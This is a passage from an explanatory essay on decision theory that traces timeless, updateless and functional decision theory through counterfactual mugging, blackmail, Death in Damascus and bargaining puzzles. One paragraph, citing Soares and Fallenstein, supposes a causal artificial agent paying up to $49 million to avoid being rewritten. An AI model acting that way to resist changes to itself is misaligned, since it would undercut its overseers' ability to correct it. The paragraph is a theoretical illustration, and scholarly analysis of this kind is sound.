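The two versions can still disagree when a plan is evidence of something earlier. Suppose the Predictor creates a one-boxer if a coin lands heads and a two-boxer if it lands tails, and fills the box according to the same toss. If the player doesn't know her own program, she can treat a plan to take one box as evidence that the coin landed heads. A causal agent would not let that evidence affect her choice. Removing updates makes EDT safer, but EDT can still favor a plan that is correlated with a good outcome without causing it.

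### The price of not updating

Yudkowsky thought that Dai might have solved one of his open problems, but that accepting the solution would be "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". He gave an example with coloured rooms. If a coin lands tails, one person wakes up in a red room. If it lands heads, one person wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake up in green ones. (A googolplex is a one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.)

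Suppose a coin is flipped and someone wakes up in a red room. If she reasons as though she were a random person among those who exist, she will be almost certain that the coin landed tails, since nearly everyone sees green after heads. An updateless agent instead compares plans for what to do on seeing red. Exactly one person sees red and carries out the plan whichever way the coin lands, so the agent gives heads and tails equal weight. The agent would accept a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $1 on tails, since accepting it gains $1 on average, while someone almost certain of tails would refuse.

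Yudkowsky nevertheless saw an argument for accepting Dai's theory. Agents who expect to face cases like Nesov's would choose to behave as the theory recommends, and nobody had found a simpler rule with that result. He wanted to check, among other things, whether it still worked if an unknown binary digit of π replaced the coin.

This substitution exposes a serious gap, because the instruction not to update on observations doesn't specify how much mathematical knowledge an agent should set aside. After someone has calculated the digit, an agent who pays is giving weight to an impossible world where it has another value. To do so, she has to evaluate her plan as if she didn't know the result, but she still needs a great deal of mathematics to work out what her plans would lead to. If she sets aside none of her mathematical knowledge, she refuses to pay, and if she sets aside too much, she can't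 compare the plans at all.

### Policy selection

Soares and Fallenstein gave the general argument for choosing a policy, their term for a mapping from observations to acts. An agent that selects policies can always do what an updating agent would do, because updating on each observation and then acting is itself a policy. It can also follow policies that an updating agent would abandon partway through. Judged by the agent's starting probabilities, the best policy is therefore at least as good as the updating one. A critic can accept this and still ask why someone who has seen tails should keep ranking policies by her earlier probabilities.

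Their main example is blackmail. A researcher who can predict an artificial agent has written a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once he releases it, he will stop it only if the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent had a policy of refusing to pay, he would not release it.

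This is a good argument against CDT, but not for preferring policy selection to TDT. The release of the virus depends on the researcher's prediction, which depends on the output of the agent's computation. When a timeless agent sets that output to "refuse", the virus disappears from the counterfactual, just as the rescue does for the hitchhiker. To show what policy selection adds to TDT, we need a case like Nesov's, where the agent has observed something that doesn't depend on her decision.

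Policy selection is not enough without a logical node. In a second version, the researcher bases his prediction on the agent's original program, which he obtained before the agent could rewrite itself. A causal agent that selects policies still pays, because nothing it does now physically affects the program he already holds. Soares and Fallenstein add that such an agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten to refuse, because it expects the researcher to release the virus anyway, and refusing would then cost it $150 million instead of $100 million.

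The table applies the theories to these cases, assuming a reliable prediction made without a conscious simulation of the agent.

| Theory | Blackmail | Blackmail using the original program | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| CDT with policy selection | Refuses | Pays | Pays, if the Predictor examines the agent after it chooses its policy |
| TDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
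| UDT | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Soares and Fallenstein present UDT as a combination of two ideas. The first is policy selection, which they trace to the philosopher David Gauthier, who defended something similar in 1994. The second is that an agent should choose the logical output of its algorithm instead of a physical act, which they credit to Yudkowsky in 2010 and, independently, to Spohn in 2012. The credit to Yudkowsky is fair, but Spohn's graph has a physical decision where Yudkowsky's has a logical node, so crediting him with the same idea is generous. On this account, TDT supplied one of the two ideas in the theory that replaced it.

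Soares and Fallenstein also explain why the starting theory matters for an agent that can rewrite itself. A causal agent that is about to be copied and made to play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy would rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy would then cooperate too. After the copying, it would see no reason to rewrite itself, because changing one program has no physical effect on the other. They conclude that a causal agent would not reliably repair its own decision theory.

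### Functional decision theory

In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published Yudkowsky's paper and much of the later work, renamed its approach functional decision theory (FDT). MIRI announced FDT in *New paper* (2017) as its proposal for a general-purpose theory. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out in a long paper the same year, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented it to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

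FDT keeps TDT's central idea. An agent considers which output of her decision function would lead to the best result, supposing that everything else that implements the function gives the same output. Levinstein and Soares call this connection between implementations subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky's graph represents it as a logical node with arrows to several physical processes.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from an older puzzle. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in the city where Death has predicted he will be. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Under CDT, the more confident he is that he will be in one city, the better the other looks. An FDT agent supposes that Death's prediction will match whatever her decision function outputs. She expects to die in either city, so she stays if the journey costs anything.

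A timeless agent would do the same, since the arrow from D to Death's prediction leads to the same comparison. MIRI claimed that FDT gained more utility than all earlier theories in every problem the paper considered, but this case shows an advantage over CDT and not over TDT.

The change from a computation to a function matters more when the agent has observed something. A function has an output for each observation it can take as input, rather than the single output of a computation, so an agent can naturally evaluate the whole function as a policy. This still leaves open whether she should also update her probabilities on the observation. If she updates on tails, she refuses to pay Nesov's Predictor, as she would under TDT. If she uses tails only as the function's input, she pays. Defenders of FDT generally favour paying, so they side with Dai in the dispute about updating.

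The new name also removed a source of confusion. One reader of Dai's post associated the word "timeless" with the view that time is not real, which he thought was mistaken. He doubted that the theory depended on this view and suggested rewording the theory to avoid presupposing it. Another reader replied that, as far as he knew, TDT involves no claim about whether time is real, only the claim that a decision shouldn't vary with when someone considers it.

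Levinstein and Soares call FDT novel, and their abstract names EDT and CDT as its rivals without mentioning TDT. The forum post *Statistical Death in Damascus* more accurately describes FDT as the latest development of UDT and TDT. Its author later withdrew the post's calculation, but not this description. A reader who learns about FDT from the journal article could easily miss that Yudkowsky had proposed its main idea years earlier.

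### What the successors inherited

Like TDT, FDT lacks a rule for the arrows between different computations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they don't explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome if a function had an output it doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the theory's main open question. UDT has the same gap, and Dai left the problem to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine.

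Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem, which involves no contradiction because such agents are possible. This would work in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, because the Predictor examines what kind of agent she is. It would help less in the case of the two engineers who independently wrote the same program, because imagining herself as a different kind of agent gives the first agent no reason to suppose that the second is different too.

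Choosing policies also leaves unsolved some of the other problems Yudkowsky described in 2009. He said that TDT worked only when an agent could treat the other players' decisions as depending on her own choice and nothing else. A player might instead follow the rule "I'll cooperate only if you would cooperate if and only if I do". When both players reason like this, each has to know how the other's decision depends on hers before she can decide, which creates an infinite regress. Two players in identical positions can avoid the regress by assuming that they will reach the same answer. Yudkowsky had no general solution for players in different positions.

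Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev (2011), where this regress harms an updateless agent. Two players each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate him completely. He doesn't understand the agent, but he has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. The agent foresees it and writes 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing. It receives $1, while the human, who knows much less than it does, receives $9.

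Larger groups raise a further problem, which Yudkowsky heard from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each, keeping a quarter each. All six members of the new majority do better. But two of its poorer members can now make a similar offer to the four agents who have nothing, and every other agreement is open to a similar challenge. A reader pointed out that cooperative game theory already called this an empty core. Neither a logical node nor a policy shows which agreement the agents should expect.

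TDT is therefore not simply an unfinished version of its successors. Someone who rejects Yudkowsky's judgement about counterfactual mugging, and thinks an agent should keep her $100 after seeing tails, has no reason to give up updating. She can still accept the logical node for Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker, and TDT, as Yudkowsky described it in 2010, already combines that node with updating.
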